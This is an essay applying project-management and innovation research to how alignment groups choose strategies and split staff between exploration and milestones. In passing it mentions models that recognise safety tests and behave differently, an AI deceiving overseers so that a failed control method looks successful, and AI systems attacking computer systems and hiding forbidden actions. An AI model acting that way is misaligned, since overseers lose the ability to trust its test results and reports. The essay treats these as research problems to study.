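An early check is useful only if the group can change course when the result is bad, and a conventional project plan makes little allowance for that. A group can instead revise its goal and plan as results come in, or try several approaches at once and keep the best. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, built a mathematical model to explain when each option makes sense. The most useful part for a research head is the model's exact account of what a team has to know before relying on a plan.

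### The team's map of the world

The model uses the notation that Loch and colleagues later applied to Escend, in which the payoff Π depends on the state of the world, *ω*, and the team's actions, *A*. Here actions also change the state. A project that starts in state *ω* ends in

*ω*′ = *M*(*ω*, *A*)

where *M* stands for the real causes and effects, and it earns the payoff Π(*ω*′, *A*). Somebody who knew *ω* and *M* completely, and could do the calculation, would simply choose the actions with the highest payoff.

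A real team works from a partial map. It can't tell all the states apart, so it groups them into *events* and gives each event a probability. Let *X* be one of the finest events on its map. The team also has beliefs about causes, *M̂*(*X*, *A*), which are the outcomes it considers possible if it takes actions *A* when *X* is the case. According to Pich and colleagues, the usual planning methods assume that this map meets two conditions:

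- *Payoff adequacy*: Π(*ω*₁, *A*) = Π(*ω*₂, *A*) for any two states in the same event *X* and any actions *A*. In words, the differences that the team ignores do not affect the payoff, whatever the team does.
- *Transition adequacy*: *M*(*ω*, *A*) ∈ *M̂*(*X*, *A*) for every state *ω* in *X* and any actions *A*. In words, whatever really happens is among the outcomes that the team considered possible.

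Neither condition requires certainty. A team with an adequate map can write a contingency plan, which sets out in advance how it will respond to each possible signal. Suppose a team must choose between two ways of detecting a hidden behaviour. One works only if a particular word triggers the behaviour, and the other works only if nothing triggers it. The two cases are equally likely, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Choosing now has an expected value of 5. Running a reliable test for triggers first raises that to 10, so the test is worth running if the time and effort it takes are worth no more than 5.

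Sometimes there are too many contingencies to write down. Pich and colleagues observed a company moving millions of cubic yards of earth in Southern California to prepare land for houses. The moisture and type of soil at each place affected how much the company had to dig elsewhere, so the number of scenarios soon became unmanageable. Instead, the team met every week to replan. This was still planning, because the team knew what kinds of soil it might find and what to do about each. The team also sometimes found prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which it had not anticipated.

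### When something is missing from the map

Suppose an alignment team has to decide whether to release a model, and its map has two events, "passes the safety tests" and "fails them". The first event contains states in which the model is well behaved and states in which it has recognised the tests. If releasing a well-behaved model is worth 10 and releasing the other kind costs 90, the map breaks the first condition. A team that has never thought of test recognition will expect a payoff of 10. If a share *q* of the models that pass have merely recognised the tests, the real expected payoff is

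10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* = 10 − 100*q*

which is negative once *q* exceeds 10%. The team can't correct its estimate by being more cautious about probabilities, because *q* is not the probability of anything on its map.

A map can also include all the right events but link them wrongly. For example, someone may expect that training a model to resist temptation in imitation tests will either improve its behaviour everywhere or do nothing. When Anthropic tried this, the model did somewhat better on similar tests and no better in separate audits, which this person's map rules out. In Schrader, Riggs and Smith's terms, a missing factor is roughly level 2 ambiguity, and a wrong link between known factors is roughly level 1.

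A plan can be very thorough and still have these gaps. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes Circored, a plant that the American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German company Lurgi began to build in 1997. It was the first plant to turn iron ore into iron briquettes with a hydrogen process that Lurgi had tried only in a laboratory. The companies listed the risks in detail, with an estimated impact and a response for each. When they started the plant in 1999, hardly any of the listed problems occurred, but a long series of others did. For each repair, the team spent days cooling the plant and removing the explosive hydrogen, and then the next problem appeared further along the process.

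For more than a year, the project manager kept telling the board that the latest problem was unexpected but that the team would fix it. The companies replaced the project's leaders in the spring of 2000, and the plant was running properly by March 2001. De Meyer and colleagues note that the new leaders had better methods but also benefited from the repairs already made. The old team had in effect been learning by trial and error while the board judged it against a plan, and the careers of several competent people suffered. An alignment group could easily treat its staff the same way if it funds a search for the right question and then asks every month what percentage is complete.

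Complexity can make a map inadequate even when the team knows every factor. Pich and colleagues call a project complex if so many actions and conditions interact that the team cannot work out what its actions will do. Some projects are both complex and ambiguous. Loch and colleagues mention a startup that makes chemicals for cleaning industrial sewage. The products' performance depends on temperature, humidity, the container, how carefully the customer's employees handle them, and other factors, some of them unknown. The company tests several formulations before it launches one, and some still fail.

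### The three strategies

*Planning with contingencies* relies on the existing map. In *trial-and-error learning*, the team compares each result with what it expected from its map, and redraws the map when the two differ. It may design experiments for this purpose or just watch for surprises. Pich and colleagues warn that people often resist such learning, and point out that nobody can calculate its value in advance. A team can extrapolate from its gains from the last few experiments, but it may gain much more from the next one, or nothing.

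*Parallel attempts* do not require the team to understand why an approach works. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe a manager who continues two or more approaches to the same objective until there is a clear choice between them. If attempt *i* has the real payoff Πᵢ, a team with *m* attempts earns

max(Π₁, Π₂, …, Π*ₘ*)

provided that it can see the real payoffs before it chooses. If it sees only a score for each attempt, it earns the payoff of whichever attempt has the highest score, and that may be a poor one.

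The strategies also need different management:

| Strategy | Planning | Incentives | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with contingencies | Schedule the tasks, leave some spare time and money, and prepare a response to each listed risk | Reward people for meeting targets, which may depend on which risks occur | Track the share of work completed and whether any listed risk has occurred |
| Trial-and-error learning | Agree on a general aim, plan only the next tasks in detail, and keep the capacity to plan again | Reward successes and careful work, and do not punish failures that people could not control | Watch for unexpected events and record what the team has learned |
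| Parallel attempts | Plan several attempts and set a standard that the winner must meet | Share the reward for the winning attempt with the people whose attempts lost | Compare the attempts with the standard and with each other, and pass on useful results |

Incentives should depend on what people can control. Nobody knows at the start which parallel attempt will win, so a subteam that loses may have worked as well as the winner. If only the winner gains, the subteams have a reason to hide results from each other. Staff learning by trial and error may find that their original target was a mistake, and they will be slow to report this if their pay depends on meeting that target.

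Funders have to accept such changes too. De Meyer and colleagues describe a German internet company that copied Priceline by letting customers name their own prices. When this business faltered, the company developed a search engine for travel agents, which soon became its most promising product. One investor complained that he had paid for a sausage factory and was now getting fighter planes. The company closed in 2002, after the travel business shrank, and returned half of its investors' money.

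Pich and colleagues argue that their list of strategies is probably complete, because evolution has produced the same ones in three billion years. Some animals grow fur in winter, which is a contingency plan; about 5% of species can learn; and bacteria produce many variants, a few of which may survive in a new environment. But in this comparison an organism's payoff is always the number of its genes that reach the next generation, whereas an alignment group may be unsure what its payoff is. Evolution also selects variants by actual survival, so nobody has to guess which one is best.

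### Why ambiguity makes parallel attempts less informative

In 2002 there were no precise rules for choosing between the strategies. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, used simulations to look for some. Their "unforeseeable uncertainty" is what Schrader and colleagues call ambiguity.

Their simulated team searches a landscape in which each location is a possible set of decisions and its height is the payoff. The team makes small changes and keeps those that raise the payoff. If the decisions hardly affect each other, the landscape has few peaks and the team will probably reach a high one. If they interact strongly, there are many peaks, and the team can get stuck on a low one. Starting several searches in different places helps in that case, so without ambiguity the best number of parallel attempts rises with complexity.

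Sommer and Loch found that, under ambiguity, the best number of parallel attempts may fall as complexity grows. A small example shows why. A team chooses between two methods, and *a* is 0 or 1 depending on which it picks. It has overlooked a factor *w*, which is 0 in the team's tests and will be 1 in real use.

- If the payoff is *a* + *w*, the two do not interact. Method 1 wins the test, and it is also better in real use.
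- If the payoff is 1 when *a* = *w* and 0 otherwise, they do interact. Method 0 wins the test and fails in real use.

In the second case, more attempts under the same test conditions would not help, because whatever suits *w* = 0 scores best on the test. Sommer and Loch conclude that trial-and-error learning is better than parallel attempts when there is ambiguity and the team cannot run its trials in a realistic environment.

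A later experiment with people supports the part of the theory about complexity. In *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?* (Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias, 2020), participants searched for the most profitable combination of several decisions. They knew which decisions they could make, but not how these affected profit. People working together did better when the decisions interacted little, but the same number of people working separately did better when the decisions interacted a lot. A wider variety of solutions helped only in the second case. However, the researchers scored each group of people working separately by the best solution any member found. A real group has to identify that solution itself, which is easy when it knows the profit from each solution but hard when it has to judge the arguments for them.

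### Startups in Shanghai and Israel

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, tested the predictions on 58 startups in Shanghai. According to Loch and colleagues, each company filled in a ten-page questionnaire and gave a two-hour interview. The researchers measured how much ambiguity and complexity each company had faced, how much it had used each of the three strategies, and how successful it had been. They then examined which strategies were associated with success under which conditions.

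Planning was enough for companies with little ambiguity and little complexity. Trial-and-error learning was the most promising strategy when ambiguity was high. When complexity was high as well, parallel attempts did better, but only if the company could wait to choose between them until it saw how each performed in the market. A company that had to choose earlier was better off with trial and error.

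This is the best evidence on how to choose a strategy, because it compares real companies under different conditions, but it is still fairly weak evidence that the strategy caused the success. The 58 companies are split across four combinations of high and low ambiguity and complexity, which leaves an average of about 15 for each. The researchers also measured everything afterwards, so founders may remember a change of plan as learning if their company did well and as confusion if it did badly.

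Companies do not seem to follow the advice on their own. INSEAD Knowledge's *What to do when everything changes* reports on a survey of 100 Israeli telecommunications startups, 51 of which replied. Among those that faced little risk or complexity, only 40% made formal, detailed plans, although such companies have the most to gain from planning. Companies that faced a lot of uncertainty planned too much, in the researchers' view, and ran too few parallel trials, especially of technology. They described themselves as flexible, but the details of what they had done showed that they tended to keep to their plans. "Too much" and "too few" are relative to what the theory recommends, so the survey describes how these companies behaved and is not a further test of the theory.

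### Waiting for the real result

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic example of parallel attempts, and it shows that the timing of the choice can matter a great deal. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how little the project's leaders knew at the start. In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need, and they answered that they could estimate it to within a factor of ten.

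The project therefore pursued two materials, uranium and plutonium, and several ways of making a bomb from them. The preferred method was a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a second method, implosion, in which explosives would squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Early measurements of plutonium came from a tiny sample made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, the kind it would have to use in the bomb, and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the cyclotron sample. By July the laboratory knew that a plutonium gun would never work, because the chain reaction would start too soon. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion in two weeks, and a year later his staff successfully tested an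 implosion bomb.

The cyclotron sample was a proxy, and if the project had chosen its design from that sample alone, it would have had nothing ready to replace the gun. The leaders could recover because they had kept working on the second method until they could examine the real material, and because they could then test a complete bomb in the desert before using one. Lenfle adds that they sometimes combined methods instead of choosing one. No method for enriching uranium worked well enough alone, so they added one they had rejected earlier and fed each method's product into the next.

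An alignment group can also sometimes wait for the real result before choosing. Suppose a group has five ways to detect cheating by current AI coding agents. It can run all five on real work for two months, have people investigate a sample of the tasks, and then choose one. Because the group sees the performance that matters before it chooses, parallel attempts are a good strategy even if nobody fully understands why one detector is better.

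If a method is meant to control systems much more capable than any that exist, researchers can see how well it really works only once such a system is running. Even then they might not be able to tell, since a system that can deceive its overseers could make a failed method look successful. By that time a failure may also have done serious harm. The group would have to choose from tests on weaker models, much as if Oppenheimer had had to choose with only the cyclotron sample.

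The group can get closer to the condition by delaying its choice for several generations of models. It could keep working on two or three methods and compare them on every new model before release. Each comparison would be somewhat more realistic than the last, but a test result may not mean the same thing from one generation to the next, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The group can also use several methods together instead of choosing one, as the uranium engineers did. If any one of five monitors can stop a dangerous action, the group doesn't need to know which one works. But using more monitors also causes more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Combining training methods is harder, because they all change the same model and one may undo the effects of another.

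The theory gives conflicting advice when a team can neither run a realistic trial nor learn much along the way. Pich and colleagues recommend parallel attempts when the environment gives a team too little information to learn from, but they assume the team can at least observe the final payoff. Sommer and Loch recommend learning when a realistic trial is impossible, which assumes that the team gets informative results before the end. Research on future systems may lack both. Learning still seems the better choice to begin with, since the team may find out why a method works and therefore when it would stop working, while comparing methods only shows which scored highest. De Meyer and colleagues similarly suggest that an ambiguous project may have to do some learning before parallel attempts are worthwhile. Applying this to alignment is an extrapolation, because the startups could test their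 ideas in a market and the Manhattan Project could test its bomb in the desert.

Urgency is the best reason to start parallel attempts. Pich and colleagues favour them when a project needs a result quickly and learning is slow or expensive. A group that expects much more capable models within two years may not have time to study one method after another. It can still assign a few people to work out what its test measures while the others develop the methods.

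### Five approaches and one imperfect test

Suppose a group tries five independent approaches to an alignment problem, and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This looks like a strong case for parallel attempts, but the group also has to find the approach that works. Suppose its test has a sensitivity of 90%, so that it passes nine out of ten approaches that work, and a false-positive rate of 20%, so that it also passes one in five of those that don't. An approach that passes then works with probability

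(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

If several approaches pass, assume that the group picks one of them at random. Each approach passes with probability 0.27, so with *n* approaches the chance that the group adopts one that works is

(1 − 0.73*ⁿ*) × 1/3

For five approaches, this is about 26%. The chance that it adopts one that fails is about 53%, and about 21% of the time, none of them passes.

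| Approaches | False-positive rate | At least one works | Group adopts one that works | Group adopts one that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 34% | 17% |

Doubling the number of approaches from five to ten raises the chance of adopting a good one by only six percentage points, and that chance cannot exceed one in three however many approaches the group tries. Reducing the false-positive rate to 5% raises it slightly more, with only five approaches, and cuts the chance of adopting a bad one by two thirds. Lenfle reports that RAND Corporation economists who studied military research in the 1950s also found that the benefit of further attempts fell quickly after the third or fourth. An alignment group with a poor test may do better to move people from the fifth approach to improving the test.

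The figure of 41% also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose all five rely on one assumption, such as that what works on current models will work on more capable ones. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each approach has a 50% chance of working if it is true, each one still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Five teams that all use the same model and the same idea of the problem may effectively be making a single attempt.

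The false-positive rate is the hardest of these numbers to measure. The group needs approaches that are known to fail, and nobody knows which approaches fail on systems that do not exist yet. If the test's real false-positive rate for those systems is 50%, an approach that passes works only one time in six. The group can estimate the rate on models with planted faults, but this estimate depends on the same assumption about more capable models.

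### Matching the strategy to the question

Different parts of one project can need different strategies. De Meyer and colleagues would avoid parallel attempts if each attempt is very expensive, as with prototypes of a new airliner, and would avoid repeated trials if each trial is very expensive. When cost does not decide the choice, a group can judge how ambiguous each question is and then use the following table to choose a strategy for it.

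| State of the question | Strategy | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the important factors and how they are linked, and few of them interact | Planning with contingencies | Measuring how often a model cheats on an agreed set of tasks |
| The team knows the factors, but too many interact to predict the best solution | Parallel attempts, with a choice as soon as a reliable test separates them | Comparing designs for a detector of one well-defined behaviour |
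| Important factors or links may be missing, and few of them interact | Trial-and-error learning | Finding out why a model acts differently when tested |
| Factors or links may be missing, many interact, and real performance will be visible before the choice | Parallel attempts, all kept going until then | Choosing a monitor for software agents already in use |
| Factors or links may be missing, many interact, and the choice has to come before real performance is visible | Trial-and-error learning first, including research on the test itself, with one or two other approaches kept alive | Choosing a training method for systems much more capable than today's |

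## Dividing people and money between exploration and milestones

A group that plans the work on one question and learns by trial on another has to decide how many people to give each. The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that an organisation's own experience of what has worked, though the obvious guide, is biased, and that organisations that follow it tend to explore less and less.

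### Why experience favours familiar work

March uses *exploration* for search, experiment and discovery, and *exploitation* for refining and using what an organisation can already do. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular skill, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method worse than another it has never tried. Much milestone-driven work is exploitation because it builds on methods the team already trusts, though a team can also set a date for something quite new.

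The bias arises because exploration produces results later and less certainly, and those results often benefit somebody else. Suppose two people are improving a detector for lies in a model's answers, while two colleagues ask whether "lie" is the right category. The first pair can show a better score next week, but the second may have nothing to show for months, and their answer may mostly help another team. A manager who rewards whatever has worked so far will move people to the detector.

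Practice then widens the gap. In March's account, results depend on how good an activity could be and on how competent the organisation is at it. If, for simplicity, results are the product of the two, an old method with a potential of 10 and a competence of 90% yields 9, while a new method with a potential of 20 and a competence of 20% yields 4. A group that compares these results will stay with the old method and get better at it. The group will never reach 50% competence at the new method, the level at which it would match even a perfected old one.

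March also simulated an organisation of 50 people who have to learn 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Everyone starts with random beliefs, and the organisation has an official view that starts out blank. In each round, a person who disagrees with the official view on some point adopts it with probability *p*₁. The official view in turn learns from the people who currently know more than it contains. If those among them who disagree with it on a point outnumber those who agree by *k*, it stays the same with probability

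(1 − *p*₂)*ᵏ*

With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the official view changes seven times out of eight. Nobody in the model can look at the facts directly.

Everyone eventually believed the same things, some of them false. The organisation ended up knowing most when the official view changed quickly but people adopted it slowly, because people who conform at once stop contributing anything different. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the gains but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

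Newcomers could help in a similar way. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was new to the organisation. When March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each round, an organisation with fixed staff learned for a while and then declined until its official view was no better than guessing. The organisation avoided this decline when each person had a 10% chance of being replaced each round. The benefit depended on recruits not already sharing the official view, so an alignment group that hires mostly from one training programme may gain little variety from its new staff.

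March's model includes no data on how often real organisations drift. It also leaves out the hardest kind of ambiguity, because the people in it already know what the 30 questions are and cannot discover new ones.

In interpretability, the drift may go the other way, toward exploration. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects its field to do too much curiosity-driven science, because many researchers enjoy that most. This is compatible with March's argument, which depends on exploitation getting quick, clear feedback, such as a company's sales. Research groups often lack such feedback, so people's tastes have more influence. It can also be hard to tell which kind of work a group is doing. The team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders looked like basic research, but much of it was improving a known tool against a known score, which March would call exploitation.

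How much variation a group should want in its results depends on its goal. March considers an organisation that competes with *N* others for first place. If they are all alike, each has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of winning. With only one rival, a higher average is always an advantage. With many rivals, the winner usually needs an exceptionally good result, so a lower average with more variable results may give better odds. Variability is harmful if the aim is to avoid coming last. A funder who supports twenty groups in the hope that one will find a better framing can accept many failures, but a team that checks whether a model is safe to release should prefer reliable work.

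### Paying people to explore

Giving people time to explore does not help much if their pay or next contract depends on quick results. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso worked out how an employer should pay workers she wants to try something new. In a two-round version of his model, a worker can use a familiar method, try a new one or do no real work, and the employer sees only whether each round succeeds.

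Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 35% chance of being a method that always succeeds, and otherwise it never does. A worker who uses the familiar method twice produces one success on average. One who tries the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, produces

2 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

Exploring is slightly better for the employer, although it fails more often in the first round. The better choice for the worker depends on what earns a bonus. The table shows how many bonuses the worker can expect.

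| What earns a bonus | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Each success | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Each success, but the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first round | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Success in the first round only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Success in the second round only | 0.50 | 0.675 |

The threat of dismissal alone makes the worker prefer the familiar method, even with the same bonus for each success. Paying only for late success makes exploring much more attractive. Feedback also matters, because a worker who did not learn the first result could not switch back, and two rounds with the new method would produce only 0.7 successes on average.

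Manso finds that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, and that job security and timely feedback are essential. Sometimes the employer should reward early failure too. In the example, people who try the new method fail in the first round 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the familiar method, so an early failure is weak evidence that somebody explored. People who do no work also fail, but the reward for late success gives them a reason to work.

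For an alignment group, this suggests contracts that continue past a first round of failures, and promotions based on several years' work. The model is harder to apply to an ambiguous question, because the employer in it always recognises success. If nobody can tell after five years whether a new definition of deception was an advance, a bonus for late success will reward whatever the judges happen to like.

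Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2011). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing things like its location, recipe and price. They began with a previous manager's strategy, which made a reasonable profit, but they could find a better one by searching. Some received a fixed wage, some half the profits from all 20 rounds, and others half the profits from only the last ten.

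The people whose early profits did not count towards their pay explored more, and were more likely to discover a new strategy, than people on either of the other schemes. People on the fixed wage did not lose pay when they failed either, so protecting people from failure was less effective than also rewarding later success. Ederer and Manso also found evidence that the threat of dismissal discouraged innovation, and that a guaranteed payment on dismissal reduced this effect.

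Because the experiment was controlled, it is unlikely that the more adventurous people simply chose the pay scheme that suited them. But participants saw their lemonade stand's profit after every round and knew which decisions they could vary. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how pay affects the search for a better answer, but weaker evidence about how it affects the search for a better question.

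### Long grants and short ones

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit, supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and gives them great freedom to experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, gives grants with shorter review cycles and results specified in advance, and is less forgiving of failure when scientists apply for renewal.

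Azoulay and colleagues followed the work of 73 scientists, chosen by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1993, 1994 and 1995, through 2006. Because these scientists were already eminent, the researchers compared them with similarly accomplished people. This group included 393 winners of early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle awards that Slate lists, and 92 scientists who held an NIH award for highly promising projects.

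The researchers then compared changes in output:

effect = (*H*_after − *H*_before) − (*C*_after − *C*_before)

Here *H* is the average output of the Howard Hughes scientists and *C* is the comparison group's average. If *H* rose from 2 highly cited papers a year to 5 while *C* rose from 2 to 3, the estimated effect would be 2 papers a year. The subtraction removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups. The study also gave more weight to comparison scientists who had seemed likely to be selected by Howard Hughes. In a common version of this method, a scientist with an estimated chance *e* of selection counts *e*/(1 − *e*) times, so one with a 50% chance counts once and one with a 10% chance counts one ninth as much.

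Compared with the early-career prize winners, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after allowing for the papers' age. Changes in their papers' keywords suggested that they had moved into new areas.

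If these estimates are right, the extra freedom brought more hits and more flops in total, but flops grew about as fast as the number of papers. The share of papers that flopped therefore hardly changed (1.35/1.39 is about 0.97), while the share that were top hits rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39). A count of papers, however, misses projects that failed so badly that nobody published them.

The main problem is selection. Howard Hughes tries to choose people who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may know about promising unpublished results that the statistics cannot capture. Such scientists would have improved faster than the comparison group on any grant. Neither weighting people by their past records nor subtracting their earlier output removes this difference. The appointment also brings money and prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of patience. The blog Nintil calls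 the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that Azoulay is unsure whether the model would work at a larger scale, since Howard Hughes funds a narrow elite.

The study still gives some support to Manso's theory, because it finds the predicted pattern in real careers. An alignment funder could reasonably support a few researchers for five years without specifying what results they must deliver. Choosing them would be harder than it is for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, since the field is young and few researchers have a long record. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success when the problem is ambiguous, because researchers who share the same wrong framing may cite each other's papers heavily.

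### What alignment groups do now

Nobody knows what share of alignment researchers' time goes to exploration. The December 2025 review of technical AI safety estimates staff numbers for each research agenda, but a single agenda can include both exploration and work toward milestones, as sparse autoencoders do. Even for interpretability alone, Google DeepMind's team says it finds the actual balance hard to judge.

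Anthropic described its safety research in 2023 as a portfolio, meant to be useful whether alignment turned out to be easy, difficult or practically impossible. Hedging between views of the problem in this way is different from dividing time between exploration and milestones. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* divides the alignment team's work into alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. Anthropic's *Research* lists 50 posts from the alignment team, 39 from the team that stress-tests models and 35 from the interpretability team. These numbers are a poor guide to staffing, since one post may take a week and another a year, and exploration that finds nothing may produce no post.

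Anthropic's published goals give a clearer example of milestone-driven safety research. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal set in February 2026 and due by January 2027. Anthropic wanted an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It was only moderately confident of success, but it had a technical approach in mind and a clear comparison to make. It completed the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. A deadline made sense because the problem was not very ambiguous, even though success was uncertain.

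*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

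Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. These problems are urgent, and the team has unusual skills and access for working on them.

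March's argument is still a reason to be careful. Work that helps with this month's incident gets faster and clearer feedback than a theory of neural networks, so an organisation might shift to it whether or not the shift is wise. Lindsey's reasons may be good, but an organisation drifting in the way March describes would also see a good reason for each shift. One safeguard would be to decide now how much long-term work to keep when the next urgent request arrives.

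Research with a short horizon can still be exploratory. Before the shift, Lindsey's team began with loose questions and followed its curiosity, and Google DeepMind considered the team unusually successful at this. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They had no definite question until they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to that character. They could then ask whether strengthening that direction would make the model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it less capable. The team's curiosity about Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests had led to useful results before that model's release. How soon work should produce results and how exactly people can specify it in advance are separate choices, and a research head has to budget for both.

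### Must researchers explain how their work will help?

Google DeepMind's team recommends that researchers start from a theory of how their work could help AI go well. For exploratory projects, it relaxes this and asks them to look for a practical test at the end. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in a comment on the team's 2025 essay that this approach steers people away from important discoveries. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have foreseen the effects of theories they had not yet invented. He also thought that considering only plans that would work within ten years would have given them a sense of scarcity and tension.

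Ngo wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence. He contrasts this with engineering that tries to make models more aligned without such an explanation, and with work that mainly helps to persuade politicians. He worries that one kind of work may turn into another. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could help to fix them, but it could also drift towards producing evidence for politicians and lab leaders. He accepts that engineering may reduce the risk, but thinks this would require some luck and that engineering could easily do harm as well.

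Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially. He argued that most progress happens incrementally, so anyone who thinks the problem can be handled that way should lean towards doing so. He gave the example of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which could prevent a catastrophe, although people might not know in advance that it would. That uncertainty matters to Ngo, who would like a method that researchers can tell is successful before they have to rely on it.

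Shah also offered an argument about probabilities. Suppose the chance that things go well is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* stands for everything that affects success. A project that adds 0.1 to *x* raises *P* from 50% to about 52.5%, but if *P* starts at 1%, the same project raises it only to about 1.1%. Small improvements are therefore worth most when the outcome is in doubt. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so Shah found it odd that he expects so little from engineering.

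The curve doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on people being able to tell which projects add to *x*. Shah recognised that someone could reject its conclusion by denying this, though he thought few people would. Ngo seems fairly close to that view. He said he was confused about whether much of the field's work, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities and almost all governance work, was good or bad on balance. Shah accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expected the field as a whole to reduce the risk considerably.

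Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that the field had advanced by pausing its attempt to understand thinking and pursuing measurable scores instead. Both explanations would be hard to test.

People who agree about everything else may still choose differently if they expect different amounts of time before powerful AI arrives. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. A discovery that takes eight years then has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of coming in time, and a one-year project has a 90% chance, so the discovery has to be about twice as valuable to be the better bet. If the yearly chance is 30%, those chances fall to 6% and 70%, and the discovery has to be about twelve times as valuable. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI will arrive within two to five years,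 though it would favour quick feedback even if it had twenty years.

The two beliefs combine roughly as follows.

| | Partial solutions reduce the risk a lot | Partial solutions hardly help |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI within about five years | Mostly milestones and short explorations tied to current models | A few long shots, and efforts to gain more time |
| Powerful AI in twenty years or more | A mixture, with some patient basic research | Mostly basic research |

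A research head can use the table without settling the dispute by asking the people who set the budget where they would place themselves in it. Their answers may show that two people arguing about the number of explorers actually disagree about dates.

The evidence on pay and grants supports Ngo's view that demands for quick, predictable results can discourage discovery, but it cannot show whether a discovery would reduce the risk from AI more than several modest improvements would. Google DeepMind's team is divided on how much undirected science to do, but agrees that ideally some fraction of the field should do it.

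### A budget for twelve researchers

For example, a group of 12 researchers could have four explore in pairs while the other eight work towards milestones. Each exploration has a time box, a fixed length after which the pair must decide what to do next. Google DeepMind's team aims for two weeks. At that length, two pairs can complete 52 explorations in a year, and if one in ten produces a question worth pursuing, the group gets about five new questions. With six-week boxes, each pair can complete eight explorations in a year, or 16 altogether.

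| Length of time box | Explorations a year | Chance that each finds a question | New questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 52 | 10% | 5.2 |
| Six weeks | 16 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Six weeks | 16 | 27% | 4.3 |
| Six weeks | 16 | 33% | 5.3 |

So the longer boxes need a yield of about one in three to match the shorter ones. We would expect the 27% if six weeks were like three separate two-week attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, since 1 − 0.9³ is about 0.27. Longer boxes are better only if people find more in the later weeks than in the early ones.

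If the first week of every exploration goes into obtaining data and getting software to run, a two-week exploration leaves one useful week and a six-week exploration leaves five. Over a year, the group then gets 52 useful weeks from two-week explorations and 80 from six-week ones. Short explorations suit a pair that can start immediately with simple methods, such as changing a prompt or reading a model's reasoning. A pair that has to train its own models may need the longer ones.

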